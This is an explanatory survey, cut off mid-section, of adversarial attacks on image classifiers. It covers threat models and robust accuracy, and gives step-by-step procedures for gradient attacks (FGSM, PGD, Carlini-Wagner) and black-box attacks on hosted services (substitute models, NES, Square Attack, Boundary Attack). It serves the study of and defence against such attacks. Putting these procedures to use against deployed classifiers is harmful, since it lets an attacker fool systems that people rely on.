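# Adversarial examples in image classifiers: the standard threat model and the attacks it leaves out

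## What is an adversarial example, and what does a threat model specify?

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are altered photographs. For example, an attacker takes a picture of a dog that an image classifier labels correctly and changes its pixel values by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then labels the picture "ostrich".

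Researchers define "adversarial example" differently. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, include any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) reserves the term for a natural-looking input made by a small, well-crafted change to a real one. The broad definition also covers stickers, pasted objects and written words, which are not small changes. The narrow one appeals to researchers largely because it can be written as a single inequality, and most attacks, defences and benchmarks rely on it.

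### What an image classifier computes

To a computer, a colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for the brightness of red, green and blue. They range from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide them by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. CIFAR-10, a standard test collection, consists of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten equally large classes such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Each image is therefore 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. ImageNet, the other main collection in this field, holds much larger photographs, and the usual version has 1,000 classes, some as narrow as a single breed of dog. A model that takes ImageNet pictures at 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, receives 150,528 numbers for each.

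A classifier is a function that turns such a list into one score per class. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for "cat", "dog" and "ship" become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability, in this case "cat". In a neural network, the function is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and the scores depend on many adjustable numbers called weights.

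Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a measure of error called the loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the picture shows a cat and 2.41 if it shows a ship. The training program runs labelled images through the network, calculates how fast the loss would change with each weight, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Together, these rates of change are the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.

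The same calculus also works when the weights are fixed and the image varies. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which has one number for every colour value in the image. As the textbook chapter *Adversarial Examples* explains, a positive number means that increasing the colour value raises the loss, and a negative number means that decreasing it does. An attacker who has the gradient knows whether to increase or decrease each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. Several algorithms use this information to construct an attack.

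### Measuring a change

Let x be the original image, δ the list of changes and x + δ the altered image. Three distances are commonly used to measure how small δ is. The ℓ∞ distance is the size of the largest single change. The ℓ2 distance is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ0 distance is the number of values that differ. Suppose an attacker raises one colour value by 3 brightness steps, lowers another by 4 and leaves the rest alone. The ℓ∞ distance is then 4 steps, the ℓ2 distance is 5 steps and the ℓ0 distance is 2 values.

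Epsilon (ε) is the largest distance allowed between the original image and the altered one. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of hardened classifiers, sets the ℓ∞ limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet. Under the first limit, an attacker may change every colour value in the image by up to 8 of the 255 steps, or about 3% of the full range. For ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10, the limit is 0.5, with colour values scaled from 0 to 1.

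These two CIFAR-10 limits describe different attackers, because each allows changes that the other forbids. Changing every value by 8 steps gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit. Changing a single value by 100 steps stays within the ℓ2 limit but is more than twelve times the ℓ∞ limit. So calling a model "robust" means little without stating the distance and ε.

### The first discoveries

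Attacks on classifiers are older than deep learning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces early instances to 1988 and to 2004 work on spam filters. Those filters were linear classifiers, which multiply each input number by a fixed weight and add up the results, so a spammer who knew the weights could easily tell which words to insert. For a time, many researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers might resist attacks better.

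*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013; open copy 2017) describes an attack that changes an input step by step, following the gradient of the classifier's score with respect to the input while staying within a set distance of the starting point. A small demonstration targeted a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. The attack could change the image's 784 grey pixels by up to 5,000 brightness steps in total. The machine classified the altered 3 as a 7, although the image hardly looked like a 7.

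Their main test used detectors that identified malicious PDF files by counting keywords. The attacker could add keywords but not remove any, since removal might corrupt the file. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get past a linear detector, and an attacker who had only a substitute model, trained on 100 files, did nearly as well. Against neural networks, the search for effective additions stalled because the gradient was close to zero over wide regions, which at first made these networks seem much harder to fool. The search resumed once the researchers added a term that drew the malicious file towards legitimate ones. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a later history from the same group, credits the paper with the first adversarial examples on handwritten digits against nonlinear learners, but the paper's digit experiment used a linear classifier, and the nonlinear ones appear in the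 PDF test.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made the subject famous with *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, a study of deep image networks that gave adversarial examples their name. They had expected a network to give two nearly identical pictures the same label, because a tiny change does not normally turn one kind of object into another. To test this, they took an image x, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r, by ℓ2 distance, that would make the network label x + r as l while every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is infeasible for a neural network, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded on every sample they tried in every network they studied.

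AlexNet, a well-known ImageNet network of the time, classifies all the examples they published against it as "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two brightness steps.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the result, and a network still labelled 51% of the images correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Examples made for one network also fooled others. In the digit experiments, between 2% and 87% of them carried over, depending on the pair of models. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) points out that simple linear classifiers also have this weakness.

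### The parts of a threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats it as part of the defence. Without one, the paper argues, a claim of security is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with no limits could rewrite the network's weights. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues) covers the same points and adds the stage at which the attacker acts. It classes attacks during training as poisoning and attacks on a finished model's inputs as evasion, which includes adversarial examples in the usual sense.

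An attacker may want to make a system unavailable or make it give wrong answers. The taxonomy puts attacks that extract training data or copy a model in a separate category, privacy. An attacker who wants wrong answers may accept any error or want a particular one. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses C for the classifier, x_adv for the adversarial example, y for the true label and y* for the label the attacker chose. An untargeted attack succeeds if C(x_adv) ≠ y, and a targeted attack succeeds if C(x_adv) = y*. Targeted attacks are harder, but an attacker who wants a stop sign to be classified as one specific other sign needs a targeted attack.

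The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the whole system including its weights, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send in images and see the answers. Gray-box attacks fall in between, as when the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker fully knows how the defence works. They take this from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

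What the attacker is able to change matters most for the attacks that small perturbations leave out. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish six capabilities:

| Capability | What it means for an image classifier | Attack that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing data control | Altering the images that the finished model receives | Evasion |
| Training data control | Inserting or altering some of the training images | Data poisoning |
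| Label limit | No say over the labels of the altered training images | Clean-label poisoning |
| Model control | Changing the weights | Model poisoning |
| Source code control | Changing the training code or the libraries it calls | Backdoors, where the owner outsources training |
| Query access | Sending in images and receiving predictions | Black-box evasion |

The label limit is a restriction on the attacker, although it is listed with the capabilities. A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes the classifier give the attacker's label whenever a certain trigger appears. It typically requires two of the capabilities, because the attacker plants the rule through the training data and later puts the trigger into a test image. The list has no separate entry for control of the software that resizes or crops a picture before the network receives it, and the closest entry is source code control.

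Gilmer and colleagues describe five levels of freedom for an attacker who controls test images. At the strictest level, the attacker is assigned an image and must return one that a person could not tell from it. The next level only requires the content to survive, so that a picture of a certain person still clearly shows that person. Two looser levels let the attacker submit any image that would not arouse suspicion, or any image with the required content, such as any picture of a cat. The last level has no constraint.

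### The standard threat model and robust accuracy

Most research on adversarial examples in images fills in these blanks the same way. The attacker acts on a finished model, knows it fully, and may alter each test image within a small distance of the original. Usually any wrong label will do. Let f(x) be the label that the classifier gives to image x, and y the true label. The attacker wins on that image if there is some δ such that

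‖δ‖ ≤ ε and f(x + δ) ≠ y,

where x + δ must still be a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1. The collection of altered images that the rule allows is the perturbation set. Szegedy and colleagues had asked for the smallest change that works; the standard threat model fixes the budget first and asks whether any change within it works. The two questions are close relatives, because an untargeted attacker wins exactly when the smallest successful change is no larger than ε.

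Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly for every δ in the budget. The budget includes δ = 0, so robust accuracy can never exceed ordinary accuracy. Croce and colleagues note that computing it exactly is in general intractable, even for single-layer networks. With ε = 8/255, each of the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, so the perturbation set of a single image can hold 17^3,072 images, a number about 3,780 digits long.

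In practice, researchers run strong attacks and measure the share of images the classifier still labels correctly. This share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an attack can miss a perturbation that would have changed the label. A lower bound is the share of images that are labeled correctly and have a certificate, which is a proof that no change within a stated distance alters the prediction for that image.

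*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the hardened models on the RobustBench leaderboard. The most robust of its 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 correctly labels 93.6% of ordinary test images and 75.28% under attack. This means that for roughly 18 images in every hundred, the model is right until someone changes the pixels by at most eight brightness steps. The 30 ImageNet models average 73.12% accuracy on ordinary images and 46.69% under attack at 4/255.

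Researchers choose a small ε so that the true label of the altered picture is still y. The formula counts a changed prediction as an error, which is fair only if the true label stays the same. Croce and colleagues use limits at which every ordinary image in the perturbation set should keep its label, and Carlini and colleagues give the same assumption as the motive for the whole definition. The assumption lets a program do the scoring, without people having to relabel each attacked image.

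If ε is too large, accuracy under attack is no longer a useful measure. At 128/255, an attacker could turn any picture into the same uniform grey square. A classifier gives that square one label, so no classifier could score above 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of equal size. At 255/255, the attacker could replace a cat with a dog, and a classifier that correctly answered "dog" would be marked wrong.

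A limit on perturbation size that preserves an image's true label may not match what real attackers do. Gilmer and colleagues argue that attackers rarely need to keep their changes so small, while *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) calls perturbations of 8/255 unrealistically strong because simple detectors catch nearly all such images. Croce and colleagues themselves consider robustness to small perturbations necessary but not sufficient.

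Carlini and colleagues argue that if a defence's designers claim it withstands changes up to a stated ε, only an attack within that ε refutes the claim. They also value work on other kinds of attack, which may show that the defence is of limited use.

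## How does an attacker with the gradient compute a perturbation?

The classic white-box attacks all use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Some search for the smallest change that produces a wrong label, and others maximize the loss while keeping the change within a fixed limit ε.

The attacker's aim determines which loss to use. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label y until another label becomes more probable, while a targeted attack lowers the loss for a chosen label t. With two classes, the attacks are equivalent. With 1,000 classes, it may be easy to make "beagle" less probable for a photo of a beagle but much harder to make "ostrich" the most probable label.

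### The L-BFGS attack

In their search for the smallest change r that gives x the label l, Szegedy and colleagues could not simply hand that condition to an optimiser, because the label jumps from one class to another and has no useful gradient. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised

c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l), with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

The first term keeps the altered image close to the original, and the second falls as the network gives l more probability. The constant c balances the two. The attacker solves the problem for many values of c with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimisation algorithm, and keeps the closest image that the network labels l.

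If the loss were convex, this procedure would find the smallest successful change. A neural network's loss has many local minima, so the result is only an upper limit on the size of that change. The attack is also slow because each image requires a series of optimisations.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy replaced the search with a single gradient calculation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) sets

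x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)),

where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient with respect to the pixels and the sign function turns each of its entries into +1 or −1. Every colour value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Under an ℓ∞ limit each value has its own allowance, so the attacker gains nothing by leaving part of it unused. The targeted version subtracts the step and uses the loss for the chosen label: x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, t)).

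For a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM gives the most damaging change that the ℓ∞ limit allows. Suppose such a classifier separates cats from dogs in images the size of those in CIFAR-10. It calculates a score w·x + b and answers "cat" if the score is positive. Each of its 3,072 weights is +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain picture of a cat scores 0.5. The attacker lowers every colour value that has a positive weight and raises every value that has a negative one. With ε = 8/255, the score falls by

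ε‖w‖₁ = 8/255 × 3,072 × 0.01 ≈ 0.96,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the sizes of the weights. The new score is −0.46 and the classifier answers "dog". This assumes that no colour value starts so near 0 or 1 that it cannot move the full eight steps. In fact, five steps would have been enough.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides the direction of each change. Every value still moves by eight steps, but most of the effects cancel. The score changes by zero on average, with a standard deviation of

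ε‖w‖₂ = 8/255 × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017.

A random change would reverse the label only if its effect were about 29 standard deviations from the average. The sign attack has about 55 (√3,072) times the effect of typical random noise of the same size. For an image with 150,528 values, the ratio would be about 388 if the weights were again equal in size. This is why heavy noise can leave a label intact while a faint change in the right direction reverses it.

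The result also depends on how distance is measured. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker's best direction is along w, and a change of length 0.5, the RobustBench limit, lowers the score by only about 0.28. No ℓ2 attack within that limit can therefore change how the cat picture is classified, although an attack within the ℓ∞ limit can. The smallest ℓ2 change that takes the picture to the boundary has length 0.5/‖w‖₂, or about 0.90.

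### DeepFool and universal perturbations

DeepFool, an untargeted ℓ2 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, extends this distance calculation to neural networks. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker treats the network as if it were linear, with flat boundaries between classes, and calculates the shortest route across one of them. Because the real boundaries are curved, the attacker takes a step along this route, recalculates and repeats until the label changes. DeepFool is efficient and finds closer adversarial examples than the L-BFGS attack does.

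A universal perturbation is a single δ that changes the labels of most images the attacker adds it to. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in a separate paper. The linear example shows why such a δ is possible. The attack there depends only on the signs of the weights, so the same δ lowers the score of every cat picture by 0.96. A neural network's gradient varies between images, so the attacker has to find one δ that works across a whole collection.

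### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The gradient at x describes the loss accurately only close to x. Eight brightness steps away, the direction that raises the loss may be different. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took several smaller steps and recalculated the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated this method as projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard tool for optimisation under constraints, and added random starting points. Each step computes

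x_(k+1) = Π(x_k + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(x_k, y))),

where x_k is the image after k steps, α is the step size and Π is a projection that brings the image back into the perturbation set. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker proceeds as follows:

1. Add a random amount between −ε and ε to each colour value of the original image.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Move every colour value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
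4. Return any value that is now more than ε from its original to the nearest allowed value, and do the same for any value outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times. If time allows, start again from another random point and keep the best result.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used an ε of 8 brightness steps and an α of 2. A colour value that was originally 100 and starts at 97 reaches 107 after five upward moves. A sixth would bring it to 109, so the projection returns it to 108. If the gradient then changes sign, the next move lowers it to 106, a correction FGSM cannot make. For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the step and uses the loss for t. Under an ℓ2 limit, the attacker moves along the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks δ if it grows longer than ε.

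PGD, which takes many steps, can succeed where the one-step FGSM fails. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples, which then classified 95.1% of FGSM-attacked CIFAR-10 test images correctly, more than the 90.3% it achieved on ordinary ones. Under PGD with the same ε, its accuracy was 0.0%. Testing with FGSM alone would have made the network look nearly invulnerable, because FGSM produces a narrow range of altered images and the network had learned to recognise those in particular.

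PGD may also miss the worst perturbation, since it can stop at a local maximum of the loss. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final images were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no extreme values. The researchers conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much better maxima. The experiment supports this but doesn't prove it, because any number of random starts could miss an isolated higher maximum. Using more steps and restarts can also strengthen the attack. Against a handwritten-digit network that the researchers had trained on PGD examples to resist attacks, 40 steps from one start left accuracy at 93.2%, while 100 steps from each of 20 starts reduced it to 89.3%.

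### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest change and redesigned the penalty. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ),

where f measures how far the target class t is from winning:

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)_i − Z(x′)_t , −κ ).

Z(x′)_i is the network's logit for class i, its score before the softmax. If the target scores 3 and the best other class scores 5, f is 2. With κ = 0, f reaches zero when the two scores are equal, and from then on only the distance term matters. With κ = 4, f keeps falling until the target leads by 4. A larger κ makes the network more confident in the wrong answer but usually requires a larger change to the image. For an untargeted attack, an attacker can run the search for every wrong label and take the closest result, or save time by using the true class's lead over the highest-scoring other class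 as f.

They chose this f after comparing seven candidates. In tests on handwritten digits with random targets, cross-entropy produced changes about a quarter larger than this f did. They argue that functions built on the softmax probabilities can be hard to balance against distance, because the target's probability barely moves near the original image and then rises steeply. A c large enough to start the search is far too large later on, when the distance term then has little effect on the optimisation. The logits change much more evenly.

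The attack must also keep the colour values between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every w gives a valid image, and the attacker can use any ordinary optimiser. They ran theirs for up to 10,000 steps for each value of c, and chose c by binary search. They then rounded the result to whole brightness levels. Their changes were often so small that rounding could undo them, and when it did, they repaired the image by altering one pixel value at a time.

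Carlini and Wagner adapt their ℓ2 attack to the ℓ0 and ℓ∞ distances. For ℓ0, they run the ℓ2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. For ℓ∞, they penalise only changes above a threshold and lower the threshold by a tenth after each success.

The three new attacks were aimed mainly at defensive distillation, a defence that had reportedly cut attackers' success from 95% to 0.5%, and all three succeeded on every image. The defence had made the logits roughly 100 times larger, which pushed the softmax probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded their gradient to zero. Older attacks stopped because they had no gradient to follow, although adversarial examples still existed close to the original images.

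### Early results

These results date from 2014 to 2017 and concern networks without any defence, so they do not indicate how hardened models perform today. Distances are for colour values scaled from 0 to 1, except in the row for preprocessed images. MNIST is the standard collection of handwritten digits.

| Attack | Data and network | Size of change | Success or error rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
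| FGSM, untargeted | MNIST, maxout network | ℓ∞ = 0.25 | 89.4% | *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* |
| FGSM, untargeted | CIFAR-10 (preprocessed), maxout network | ℓ∞ = 0.1 | 87.15% | *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* |
| FGSM, untargeted | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 67.3% | Mądry and colleagues |
| PGD, 20 steps, untargeted | CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | ℓ∞ = 8/255 | 96.5% | Mądry and colleagues |
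| DeepFool, untargeted | ImageNet, Inception v3 | mean ℓ2 of 0.91 | 100% | Carlini and Wagner |
| Carlini–Wagner, untargeted | ImageNet, Inception v3 | mean ℓ2 of 0.32 | 100% | Carlini and Wagner |
| FGSM, random target | ImageNet, Inception v3 | mean ℓ∞ of 0.064 when successful | 2% | Carlini and Wagner |
| Carlini–Wagner, random target | ImageNet, Inception v3 | mean ℓ∞ of 0.006 | 100% | Carlini and Wagner |

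FGSM's success depended heavily on the target. When any wrong label would do, it fooled Inception v3 on every image with an average change of 0.004, about one brightness step. With a random target label, it almost always failed, whatever the step size. The iterative version, which takes many steps, reached random targets 99% of the time.

Two of Carlini and Wagner's claims slightly overstate their results. They write that changing the lowest bit of each pixel can produce any label on ImageNet, but their average ℓ∞ change was about 1.5 brightness steps for random targets and 2.5 for the least likely label. They also claim to find closer adversarial examples than all earlier attacks, yet on CIFAR-10 the iterative sign attack needed a slightly smaller ℓ∞ change for the easiest target (0.0078 against 0.0092). Their advantage under ℓ2 is much clearer.

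### Why do these perturbations exist?

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* argues that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Researchers had at first suspected that the networks were too nonlinear and had overfitted their training data, which would leave small pockets of error between the training images. Designers favour components that behave almost linearly because they make training easier. In a linear function of n inputs with weights of average magnitude m, shifting each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by εmn, as in the cat example. The total effect grows with n, even though no single input changes by more than ε.

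Several experiments support this account. FGSM relies on a linear approximation and still fools most undefended networks. As an image moved along the FGSM direction, the class scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong labels filled long continuous stretches instead of scattered pockets. Training on random noise barely helped, as the coin-toss calculation would suggest. A network trained with random changes of ±ε still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images. A radial basis function network, whose units respond only near particular points, is much less linear. It misclassified 55.4%, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. It also generalises poorly.

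Linearity could also explain why different networks make the same mistakes. If they all resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data, similar perturbations should fool them. When a maxout network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial image, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

The linear approximation of the loss is less accurate further from the original image. Mądry and colleagues found successful perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the starting image, which could not happen if the loss were linear throughout the perturbation set. The large gap between FGSM and PGD results on CIFAR-10 also shows that the loss is nonlinear within eight brightness steps. Linearity also doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond so strongly to patterns people cannot see.

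In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue that those patterns are useful. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive, and robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each image. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Suppose the score in the cat example averages 0.5 for cats and −0.5 for dogs. The score helps tell them apart, but an attacker who can move it by 0.96 can make the average negative for cats and positive for dogs. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage the network from using such a feature.

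Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain useful information. For each training image, they picked a random class t, changed the image slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it t, and stored the result with the label t. A picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat", and nearly all of the new labels would look wrong to a person. They then trained a new network on these images and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

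The new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained normally and 10% for guessing. On a reduced version of ImageNet it reached 87.9%, compared with 96.6%. The visible content of the training pictures was almost unrelated to their labels, so the network must have learned mostly from the perturbations, and what it learned applied to unaltered photographs.

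A harder version of the experiment removes some of the doubt about leftover visible clues. Each new label depended on the old one, so every dog, for example, was relabeled "cat". A network that learned only the visible content would call real dogs "cat" and get almost everything wrong. The trained network still scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the reduced ImageNet.

In another experiment, they did the reverse. They used a hardened network to rebuild the training images, keeping mainly the features that network relied on. A classifier trained on these images in the ordinary way was substantially resistant to attack. This is evidence against blaming the network's design alone, because changing the data made a difference even without adversarial training.

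Critics have questioned how widely these findings apply. Gabriel Goh showed that the random-label collection leaks a small amount of robust information, and Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn anything useful about ordinary images. Ilyas and colleagues report both results and accept that there may be other causes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls examples like Nakkiran's "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

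The nature of the non-robust features is also uncertain. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless quirks of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether they are useful, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

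A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. A layer with n units has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold many more features if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference: activating one feature slightly activates every feature that overlaps with it. An ordinary image activates few features, and the network learns to suppress the resulting small errors. But an attacker can activate many features at once so that their effects on one target add up, much as the 3,072 small changes did in the linear example.

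Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea on small models that compressed 100 features into 20 units and then reconstructed them. They varied the amount of superposition by changing how often each feature appeared in the data. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, apart from a dip at one arrangement of features. Training the models on attacked inputs reduced superposition.

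For ResNet18 on ImageNet, a real network, the evidence was only indirect. Sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a layer's activity into separate features, reconstructed the activity of hardened versions more accurately, which suggests less superposition. PGD images activated about 2.8 times as many features in the last group of layers as ordinary images did. FGSM images activated only 1.02 times as many there, so any damage FGSM does in those layers does not require a large rise in the number of active features.

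Researchers do not dispute the arithmetic of the linear explanation, or the finding that some perturbations contain information a network can use to classify ordinary images, but they disagree about what causes most adversarial examples in real networks. Gorton and Lewis consider superposition a possible primary cause. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability, and presents it as a complement to other explanations.

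The relabelling experiment fits more than one theory. Ilyas and colleagues attribute its result to predictive patterns in the data. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations activate interfering combinations of useful circuits, which would also help a new network learn. One could separate these accounts by changing the amount of superposition in a real image network, keeping its training data the same and measuring its robustness. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing this.

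## What must the attacker know, and do real attackers work this way?

The attacks in the previous section all use the gradient, which the attacker calculates from the network's weights. Companies that run classifiers rarely give the weights to outsiders. An attacker without them can still find adversarial examples by attacking a similar network, or by changing an image and watching how the target's scores, or only its label, change.

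### Transfer from a substitute model

Adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, as Szegedy and colleagues had noticed. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, turned this into an attack on a classifier that reveals nothing but the label it gives to each image. The attacker trains a substitute network to imitate the target:

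1. Collect a few images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each handwritten digit.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Send the images to the target and record its labels.
4. Train the substitute on the labelled images.
5. For each image x, create a new one, x + λ · sign(∇ₓ F_l(x)), where F_l is the substitute's output for the label l that the target gave to x, and λ is a step size such as 0.1.
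6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then attack the finished substitute with FGSM and send the results to the target.

Step 5 moves each image in a direction that quickly changes the substitute's output. The target's labels for the new images help the substitute learn the boundaries between classes. Papernot and colleagues also tried using random noise to choose new images, but substitutes trained that way did not learn.

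For their main test, they uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them and kept its design and weights secret. The network was 94.97% accurate. A substitute that started from 150 other MNIST images produced adversarial examples that MetaMind's network misclassified 84.24% of the time. Another substitute started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad, and its examples were misclassified 78.72% of the time. The collection doubles in every round, so six rounds turned those 100 drawings into 6,400 images for MetaMind's network to label.

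The substitutes were mediocre classifiers, with 81.20% and 67.00% accuracy on ordinary digits, but they only had to resemble the target closely enough for the same perturbations to work on both. Both results used large perturbations, with ε = 0.3, or about 77 brightness steps. A white digit on a black background is still legible after a change of that size, but it is almost ten times the usual limit for CIFAR-10.

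The substitute's design also matters. In a test of nine designs at ε = 0.4, the target misclassified between 43.48% and 75.74% of the adversarial examples, depending on the substitute. That range is wide, although Papernot and colleagues call the effect limited. The most successful substitute had the same design as the target.

In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow reduced the number of queries by creating new training images from only a random selection of the existing ones in later rounds. With 800 queries, they made a model hosted by Amazon misclassify 96.19% of their adversarial examples and one hosted by Google misclassify 88.94%. Hiding the target's gradients does not protect against this attack, because the attacker uses the gradients of the substitute model.

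### Searching with the target's scores

Some classifiers return a probability for each class as well as a label. An attacker can then calculate the loss and estimate its gradient directly. The simplest method raises one colour value slightly, lowers it by the same amount, and compares the results:

∂loss/∂x_i ≈ [loss(x + h·e_i) − loss(x − h·e_i)] / 2h,

where h is a small number and e_i is a change to colour value i alone. This takes two queries per value, so a complete gradient costs 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 image and 301,056 for a 224 by 224 photograph. Forty steps of PGD on the photograph would take about 12 million.

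ZOO, short for zeroth-order optimisation, saves queries by estimating the gradient for a few colour values at a time and updating those before moving on to others. It still needs many queries for large images. Dreadnode, which supplies software for testing AI systems against attacks, describes it as "powerful but query-hungry in high dimensions".

The NES attack, named after natural evolution strategies, changes all the values at once. The attacker draws n random directions u_1 to u_n, tries a small step σ forwards and backwards along each, and calculates

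g = (1 / 2σn) · Σ [loss(x + σu_i) − loss(x − σu_i)] · u_i.

The directions that raise the loss most have the greatest weight in g, which PGD then uses in place of the true gradient. With 50 directions, each step of the attack takes 100 queries, regardless of image size.

The estimate g is rough. If the loss is nearly linear over such short distances, using 50 directions gives g a cosine similarity of about 0.13 with the true gradient for a CIFAR-10 image (1 would be a perfect match). For the 224 by 224 photograph, the similarity is about 0.02, so the attacker needs more directions or more steps. But g doesn't have to be accurate, as long as the steps raise the loss on average.

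Square Attack uses random search instead of estimating a gradient. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker chooses a random square in the image, moves the colour values in it to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps the change if the loss rises. The squares become smaller as the attack continues, and each attempt uses one query. Dreadnode recommends this attack for images.

The linear cat classifier from the previous section shows how trial and error can succeed. Moving one colour value by eight brightness steps changes the classifier's score by about 0.0003. The cat picture scores 0.5, so 1,594 moves in the right direction are enough to reverse the label. An attacker who sees the exact score can test one value per query, because if a move raises the score, the opposite move lowers it. The attack takes about 1,600 queries and requires no knowledge of the weights. If the service rounded its scores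 to two decimal places, the attacker couldn't see the effect of a single move and would have to change many values at once.

### Searching with the label alone

If the target returns only a label, the attacker learns nothing from most small changes to a correctly classified picture, because the label stays the same. Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image that the target already misclassifies, such as random noise or a photograph of something else, and moves it towards the original picture. At each step, the attacker changes the image slightly at random, keeping it roughly the same distance from the original, and then moves it slightly closer. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the result and continues until the image looks like the original.

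HopSkipJump learns more from its queries by estimating the direction of the boundary between right and wrong labels:

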